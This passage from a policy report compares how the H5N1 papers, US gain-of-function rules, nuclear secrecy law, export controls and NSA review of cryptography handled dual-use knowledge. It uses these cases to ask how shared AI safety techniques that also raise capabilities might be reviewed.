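At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors clarified their results and participants discussed unpublished data. Both authors then revised their papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30, when it questioned the authors, heard new evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature, and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

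The majority gave three main reasons. They did not think the mutations in either paper produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, so they saw little chance of misuse in the near term. They also thought health officials could use the results to recognise dangerous strains in animals and to choose strains for vaccines. Finally, they worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against flu where the virus was circulating.

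The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified viruses seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, so his paper would be immediately useful to someone planning an attack. They also doubted the health benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains. His team had combined one protein from H5N1 with genes from another flu virus, and the resulting virus killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

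The two sides therefore disagreed about a fact, how dangerous the virus was, as well as about how much risk to accept. They disagreed even though all eighteen people had read the same paper and could question its author.

Some of the information the board received in March came too late for its first decision. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not been lethal to the ferrets. His team presumably knew this when it submitted the original version, and a reviewer who had followed the project would probably have known it too.

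The larger problem was that the viruses already existed, so the board could no longer ask for a weaker strain or a safer experiment. It could only recommend how much to publish. Even leaving out details was difficult, because some health officials needed them and the government had no practical way to share them with selected people. The board concluded that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research, rather than when a paper is ready for publication. The government issued its first policy on dual-use biology on March 29, the day the board began its meeting. Both papers appeared later that year.

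### Reviewing proposals before funding them

Accidents at government laboratories in 2014 increased the pressure for earlier review. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed. Researchers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration. That autumn the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause affected 21 projects and lasted until HHS introduced its extra level of review in 2017.

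Very few proposals reached that level. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, counted three by September 2022. All three involved influenza and came from the same NIH institute. Two had been affected by the pause, and HHS reviewers approved their continuation in 2018. The reviewers judged the third acceptable if the researchers took extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

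The audit does not identify who suggested the switch. The researchers could make it because they had not yet done the work, and they could still pursue their original question. A similar change to the H5N1 papers was impossible in December 2011 because the experiments were already done.

### How consistent are the reviewers?

Three referrals in five years could mean that dangerous research is rare or that agencies were failing to refer it. GAO could not rule out the second explanation because HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but the institute that had referred all three proposals had told staff in its own written guidance to include doubtful cases.

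GAO also could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise, because HHS kept their identities and qualifications secret. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this kind of research. In a later report, described in CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO found that HHS still did not routinely publish key details of the risks and the precautions taken. GAO recommended publishing review outcomes and the number of projects.

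The definition of a dangerous pathogen may also have been too narrow. The NSABB concluded in a draft review that agencies could overlook some risky work if they focused on germs likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

Gillum and colleagues' survey of American biosafety staff in spring 2024 gives another reason to doubt that three is the full number. Of 520 respondents, 63 said their workplace did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and another 44 did not know. The figures are not directly comparable, because several respondents may work at the same place, some of the research may have had other funding, and "might generate" is a looser test than "reasonably anticipated". Still, biosafety staff evidently thought such research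 was more common than the referrals suggest.

Among survey respondents who answered yes or no, 28 of 54 in government said their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, compared with 5 of 29 at commercial organisations. Respondents at workplaces with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report such research. Workplaces that do dangerous research may hire more safety staff, or larger teams may notice more of it. If the second explanation is right, some institutions with small teams are missing research they should flag.

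For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from a student competition, using questions adapted from the government's guide. One project used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and another engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project.

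On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did. Two experts chosen at random agreed on only about 60% of the possible precautions, such as extra training or keeping some details out of publications. Two of the eight experts who gave advice on the insect project wanted to stop it.

If those eight are typical, a committee of five could easily contain nobody with that view. A quarter of experts would stop the project, so the chance that five randomly chosen reviewers would all let it continue is

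(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 0.24

One expert in eight would have stopped the psilocybin project, so the chance that a committee of five includes no such expert is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or 51%. One university might therefore approve a project that another would seriously consider stopping, just because of who sits on its committee. This matters more if discussion tends to strengthen a view that everyone already holds, as Greene and colleagues suggest.

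The study probably overstates the disagreement in real reviews, because its reviewers worked alone, could not ask the researchers for more information, and judged projects that Greene and colleagues had deliberately chosen as borderline. But borderline projects are the ones that need reviewers. The lists would not have helped, since none of the four projects involved anything on them or would have required a formal review.

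The students rated each project's risk before and after answering the detailed questions, and on average their ratings hardly changed. Filling in a spillover questionnaire may likewise leave an AI researcher's opinion unchanged.

### The rules of 2026

In May 2024 the government merged its earlier policies into one that still relied partly on lists. A year later an executive order from President Trump required a replacement and suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, which makes a germ more dangerous. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20.

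The new policy applies to any biological agent rather than to a list of them. It covers research that could lead to one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these outcomes were already in the Fink report.

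Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could cause serious harm. If a proposal only has the potential to produce one, a single government-wide review body must first examine it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and those who state this falsely can lose federal funding for up to five years.

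In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, HHS's preparedness agency, ASPR, defends the change by calling the old policies "complex and subjective". But the new policy also depends heavily on judgement. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* stresses that institutions will have to distinguish a "substantial risk" from mere potential. That distinction decides whether a project faces a ban or a review. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts. That is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but Greene and colleagues' experts would probably have disagreed about it too.

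The American Society for Microbiology has a different complaint. It said the categories are broad and that shutting down the research they cover would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

It is too early to judge the results. The government gave itself until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. Funding remains suspended until the guidance and the review system are in place.

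### What AI could not copy

A list of dangerous outcomes works fairly well in biology because most biologists are not trying to produce them, for example by making a virus more contagious. In AI, most of the industry is working towards better reasoning and greater efficiency, so a list that included them would flag an enormous amount of research, and most of the flags could be false alarms. A shorter list of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would be easier to apply, but it would probably have missed RLHF, which made models more useful at almost everything.

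In AI, a researcher's intentions also reveal less about the danger of the work than they do in biology. Fouchier and Kawaoka used well-known techniques to change how a virus spread, and a reviewer could have seen the danger in a one-page proposal. A safety researcher whose work spills over into capabilities was usually trying to do something else, so even an honest, detailed proposal may give no sign of the spillover.

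The government's power over biological research comes largely from its grants. GAO found that HHS had only limited oversight of privately funded work on dangerous pathogens. The 2026 rules extend that oversight slightly by requiring institutions with federal life-science funding to report risky projects that others fund. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of the most advanced AI safety research with their own money, so the threat of losing a grant would not restrain them. Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to a funding agency is whoever allocates computing time. A review when that time is allocated could still change a project, but the company would be judging its own work.

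The 2026 policy also bars agencies from funding any life-science research in a "country of concern", however harmless the experiment. Officials were due to publish the list of such countries and institutions by mid-November. A similar rule for AI would be simple to enforce, and if it covered China, it would end federally funded safety research there regardless of whether a technique spills over.

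### When to review, and how to learn from it

The experience with flu research suggests that the timing of a review matters at least as much as its criteria.

| Stage | What reviewers can judge | What they can still change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | Aims and planned methods | The experiment itself | The flu proposal that switched to safer methods |
| During the work | Early results | Whether and how to continue | The 2026 rule on unexpected results |
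| Before publication | Finished results | What to publish, and who sees it | The two H5N1 papers |

Reviewers have the most power over a project at the start, when they have the least information about it. In AI, they have no working technique yet to test for spillover, but they can still improve the design. For instance, a funder could ask a team to build containment software that works separately from the model instead of a training method that changes the model.

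The middle stage of review looks the most promising for AI. Under the 2026 policy, biologists must keep reassessing their work. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they have to stop immediately and tell their institution and funder within 24 hours. An AI laboratory could adopt a similar rule by testing a model with and without a new technique as soon as the technique works. If capability rose by more than an agreed amount, the team would pause and consult a reviewer before refining the method or describing it to outsiders. The test would require few resources compared with the research, and it would come before the researchers had a finished paper they were eager to publish.

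Late review also has a better chance of working for a government deciding what to share than it had for the NSABB. Two journals were waiting to publish the H5N1 papers, whereas a company can hold back a finished AI technique while officials test it. But the government would need a secure way to give sensitive details to some people and not others, which the board found was missing in 2012.

Biology's new rules contain one more idea that AI could borrow. The review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. If it audits a random quarter of them, and scientists have wrongly cleared ten projects, the chance that at least one of the ten comes up for audit is

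1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

The auditors would still have to recognise the danger themselves. But over several years the audits could show roughly how often researchers miss a danger, which nobody knows for AI safety research. Officials who screened AI techniques for spillover could also test a random sample of the techniques they cleared. The policy also requires the review body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, so outsiders may eventually be able to check its judgement, which they could not do with the secret group it replaces.

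## What do secrecy law, export control and the cryptography dispute show?

The American rules for dangerous biology operate mainly through research grants. In other fields, the United States has tried three ways of controlling knowledge. It made nuclear information secret from the start, left university science open unless an agency classified it, and asked cryptographers to let an intelligence agency read their papers before publication.

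### Secrecy from the start

The Manhattan Project treated everything it learned about atomic energy as secret. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, calls this information "born classified" and notes that officials gave little thought to the principles for releasing any of it until near the end of the war. Congress kept the approach in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which has a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it. Since the definition depends on the subject, it can cover a calculation that a physicist does at home.

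Officials now apply the law less sweepingly than this suggests. Under eCFR's *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, new information must also be likely to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security" if it gets out in order to be classified. The Energy Department's director of classification makes the first decision, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private party produced without government involvement. They must do so in writing and announce it publicly, without giving details.

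The director weighs seven considerations, and two resemble questions a state would ask about a safety technique. One is whether the information would significantly help potential adversaries develop or improve nuclear weapons, which is close to asking about differential advance. The other is whether experts already know it or could easily work it out, which partly determines its counterfactual value. The rest include the risk of helping terrorists, the effect on foreign relations, and the benefits of publication for public debate and economic growth.

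In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, tested how well the government could enforce this law. It planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. Judge Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*) and an injunction later that month. He knew of no earlier American case in which a court had blocked a publication in this way. But he wrote, in a passage quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

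Much of the supposed secret was already public. According to EBSCO, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. Physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. After the Energy Department classified their letter, seven newspapers printed it. The government then gave up trying to block the article, which appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

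Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether it can make privately developed ideas secret. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, think the government was virtually certain to lose. They are not neutral, since Diffie helped invent the kind of cryptography the government later tried to restrict. But the case shows how little an injunction achieves once several people can work out the same thing, because an injunction against one magazine could not stop newspapers that were not part of the case. AI techniques would probably be even harder to contain, because many laboratories are working on the same problems and can test an idea on a model they already have.

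### How nuclear information becomes shareable

Officials can let another country see Restricted Data either by declassifying it, which lets everyone read it, or by sharing it under a formal agreement for cooperation. Otherwise, the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* forbids exchanging it with other nations until there are effective and enforceable international safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy.

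The Energy Department can declassify information only if it concludes, using the same seven considerations, that publication would not create undue risk. If the information is mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president decides if the two departments disagree. Anyone, including members of the public, may propose that information be declassified. A person with access to information who thinks it is wrongly classified can also challenge the classification, and can appeal if there is no response within 180 days.

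The regulations also separate the existence of a safety feature from its design. Officials presume that the public may know that a weapon has a fire-resistant core or explosives that are hard to set off by accident, but that detailed designs, and any weakness that could allow unauthorised use, are secret. A government could apply the same division to AI, for example by telling a rival that its laboratories train agents to report their own mistakes, but not how they score the reports. The early permissive action links on nuclear weapons were simple enough for the general idea to be useful. The division would protect some AI techniques better than others, because an engineer can benefit from an interpretability finding after hearing only the idea.

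The nuclear rules make one firm exception for safety. Officials may not keep information secret if it bears "solely" on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. Few AI safety techniques would qualify, because a technique that changes a model's behaviour usually affects its usefulness too.

### Openness by default

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were using American science to improve their weapons. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific publication had contributed little. President Reagan then issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985.

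The 1985 directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. The agency funding the research should decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and should review its grants periodically. The agency may not impose informal limits on unclassified work, such as asking a professor to keep a result quiet.

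Deciding on secrecy before the award gives researchers certainty and forces officials to justify secrecy early. The drawback is that rivals can read any research that isn't kept secret. That seemed acceptable in 1985 because open science was a minor source of Soviet gains, but it may not be for AI, where Chinese developers could learn RLHF from published American papers. An agency deciding before the award would also have been unlikely to recognise RLHF as sensitive, since the first RLHF experiments used simulated robots and Atari games.

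The directive has lasted, and Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reaffirmed it in 2010 in a memo that FAS described as nearly identical to one from 2008. But it has two large gaps. First, it covers only federally funded work at universities and laboratories and expressly distinguishes fundamental from proprietary research, so a company's unpublished safety technique falls outside it. Second, it allows restrictions that other laws impose. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole for reasserting control.

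### When telling someone counts as an export

Export law is the most important of those other laws. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. Information can be exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States or has certain other protection.

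Once a method is in a journal, a public library or an openly accessible website, the Commerce Department's export rules no longer apply to it, apart from a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Unpublished results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. COGR (2001), in a handout for research universities, explained that this exclusion leaves universities free to decide who takes part in such work and who sees it.

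So whether the rules cover an unpublished safety technique can depend on what its inventors plan to do with it. If a company means to publish the method, its researchers can probably discuss it with foreign colleagues beforehand. If it means to keep the method as a trade secret, the rules apply but may not require a licence, because the government mostly controls items on its Commerce Control List, which does not usually include general methods for training language models. However, a company needs a licence to send almost any unpublished technology to a firm on the Entity List, a blacklist to which the Commerce Department added Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, in January 2025.

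That same month the department tried to control AI models directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the framework. Later US controls have mostly concerned hardware.

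The weight control would have had little effect on sharing safety research even if it had survived. A paper on alignment training contains no weights, however much it would help a rival's model. The threshold was based on the size of a training run, and a technique that takes almost no compute to apply could fall far below it.

China has its own list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A Chinese company may not export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, it needs a government licence, and it must obtain preliminary approval before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign party. In 2020 China added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including speech synthesis, personalised recommendation and interactive interfaces that understand users. The additions did not name alignment training, though an official could perhaps read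 the entry on interactive interfaces broadly enough to cover a chatbot's training. An exchange of techniques could therefore be lawful for the American side and still need the Chinese government's permission.

### The cryptographers and the code-breakers

Of these cases, cryptography is the closest to AI safety research, because a method that protects people's messages also protects an adversary's. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, it had little competition from outside researchers. Then academics developed public-key cryptography, which allows two people to communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand.

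The government's first reactions were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that a planned conference might break arms export law. The society held it anyway, and the agency said he had acted on his own. Soon afterwards the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under penalty of up to two years in prison. The government withdrew the order after a public outcry (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

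The NSA also read grant applications. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the probable results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any result that might need classifying, and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify it.

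A committee of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system:

1. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal.
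2. The agency would return it promptly with any changes it wanted, explaining them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author could then ignore the advice and publish.

Davida was the only member to object. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful for real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that weak private encryption was a greater danger to the country than strong foreign encryption.

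By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers, by Wallerstein's count, and had found security problems in two. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives 35 papers for the same year, with changes requested in two. By early 1988 the agency had handled more than 500. It would no longer give exact figures but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* argues that the voluntary system failed and calls for legislation. The number of submissions suggests that researchers found the voluntary system tolerable, but it cannot show whether the changes protected anything.

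The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. A journal's referees would be reading the paper at the same time as the agency, so an important secret could be out before the agency had finished reviewing it. A low rate of problem papers is not reassuring if the few that matter get through.

Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography unusually well. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewer was also an expert user of the technology. AI safety has none of these advantages. Chinese researchers alone publish dozens of papers a month on the safety of advanced models, and no American agency is clearly in charge of evaluating such models.

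Expertise helped get a secrecy order lifted in 1987. Three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, had applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret that an eavesdropper could reuse. The Army requested a secrecy order, which the Patent Office had to impose, even though the researchers had already presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. The government lifted the order within two days after computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter contacted the NSA. Shamir believed that the NSA had helped, though the agency would not comment. Landau still opposes giving one agency all the reviewing, because in another case the NSA might be the agency that wants secrecy.

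### Why strong encryption spread anyway

Although the government could not control publication, it could still control products. Encryption counted as a munition, so companies needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. American computer firms made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of everything. Diffie and Landau argue that the export rules, which were aimed at foreign governments, therefore kept strong encryption out of products sold in the United States too, and left American businesses less secure.

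Officials tried to draw the line by strength. An agreement in 1992 made it easier to export certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. If a personal computer needs a month to break a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key takes it

2⁵⁶⁻⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 months

or about 5,500 years. The scale was precise, but it did not separate military from civilian use, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a general's. A limit on an AI model's capability score would have the same weakness. Hospitals and armies both want an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

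Most of the controls gradually collapsed. Phil Zimmermann wrote a free program for encrypting email that used much longer keys than the rules allowed, and MIT Press published its code as a book. The government did not challenge the publication. Programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source software themselves. In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most restrictions on exporting encryption of any key length sold to ordinary customers. It kept tighter rules for foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

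Diffie and Landau attribute the change to the internet, open-source software, foreign competition and the military's wish to buy ordinary commercial products. The delay may still have benefited the NSA, which had years of easier access to foreign messages. A government that withholds a safety technique would gain time in a similar way, but it would also have to weigh the harm to its own citizens if secrecy keeps the technique out of domestic products.

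### One alignment technique under all three

Suppose an American company has an unpublished training method that stops agents from hiding their mistakes, and wants to give it to a Chinese laboratory. The company's tests suggest that the method also makes models 2% more capable. Under each regime, American officials could examine the method without showing it to China, which avoids the disclosure problem of joint review, but what they looked for would depend on the regime.

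| | Nuclear secrecy | Directive 189 and export rules | Cryptography review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | The subject, if release would cause undue risk | Classification, or release of controlled technology to a foreigner | An author submits a paper |
| Who decides | Energy Department, sometimes with the Defense Department | Funding agency for classification; Commerce Department for licences | The author, after advice from the NSA |
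| Main cost | Delays sharing, even of safety knowledge | Rivals can read whatever researchers publish | A dangerous paper may slip through |
| Nearest question to spillover | Would it significantly help adversaries improve nuclear weapons? | Would it have military uses, and is it available elsewhere? | Would it harm the agency's work on codes? |

No law makes AI research secret from the start. If Congress passed one modelled on the nuclear rules, the company would have to wait while an official decided whether the method would "significantly" help an adversary. A gain of 2% might not count as significant, and if there were real doubt, the official would have to let the company share the method. The same official could approve 20 such methods one by one without considering their combined effect.

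Directive 189 would require nothing of the company, because the company paid for the research itself. Under the export rules, its lawyers would ask whether the method is on the control list, whether the company intends to publish it, and who the recipient is. They could answer all three questions without knowing that the method makes models more capable. If the laboratory were on the Entity List, the company would need a licence, and officials reviewing the application might then consider military use. Diffie and Landau note that in dual-use export control generally, officials also consider whether a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, which is close to asking how soon a rival would have the technique anyway. Munitions rules made no allowance for foreign availability, so officials could block a sale of encryption even if a foreign competitor was ready to make the same sale.

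A voluntary review like the NSA's would begin only if the company wrote a paper. The reviewing agency might then notice the 2% gain, but it would judge that gain by its own mission. The NSA looked for damage to its codes and its code-breaking. An agency responsible for cyber defence, judging the same way, might approve a method that helped a rival's army plan its logistics.

None of the three requires anyone to measure capability with and without the technique, or to weigh the result against the accidents the technique would prevent. The export rules also create an odd incentive to publish. A company that needs a licence to share its method privately with one Chinese laboratory can usually avoid the requirement by publishing the method. It would then need a licence only if its engineers wanted to explain details left out of the publication.
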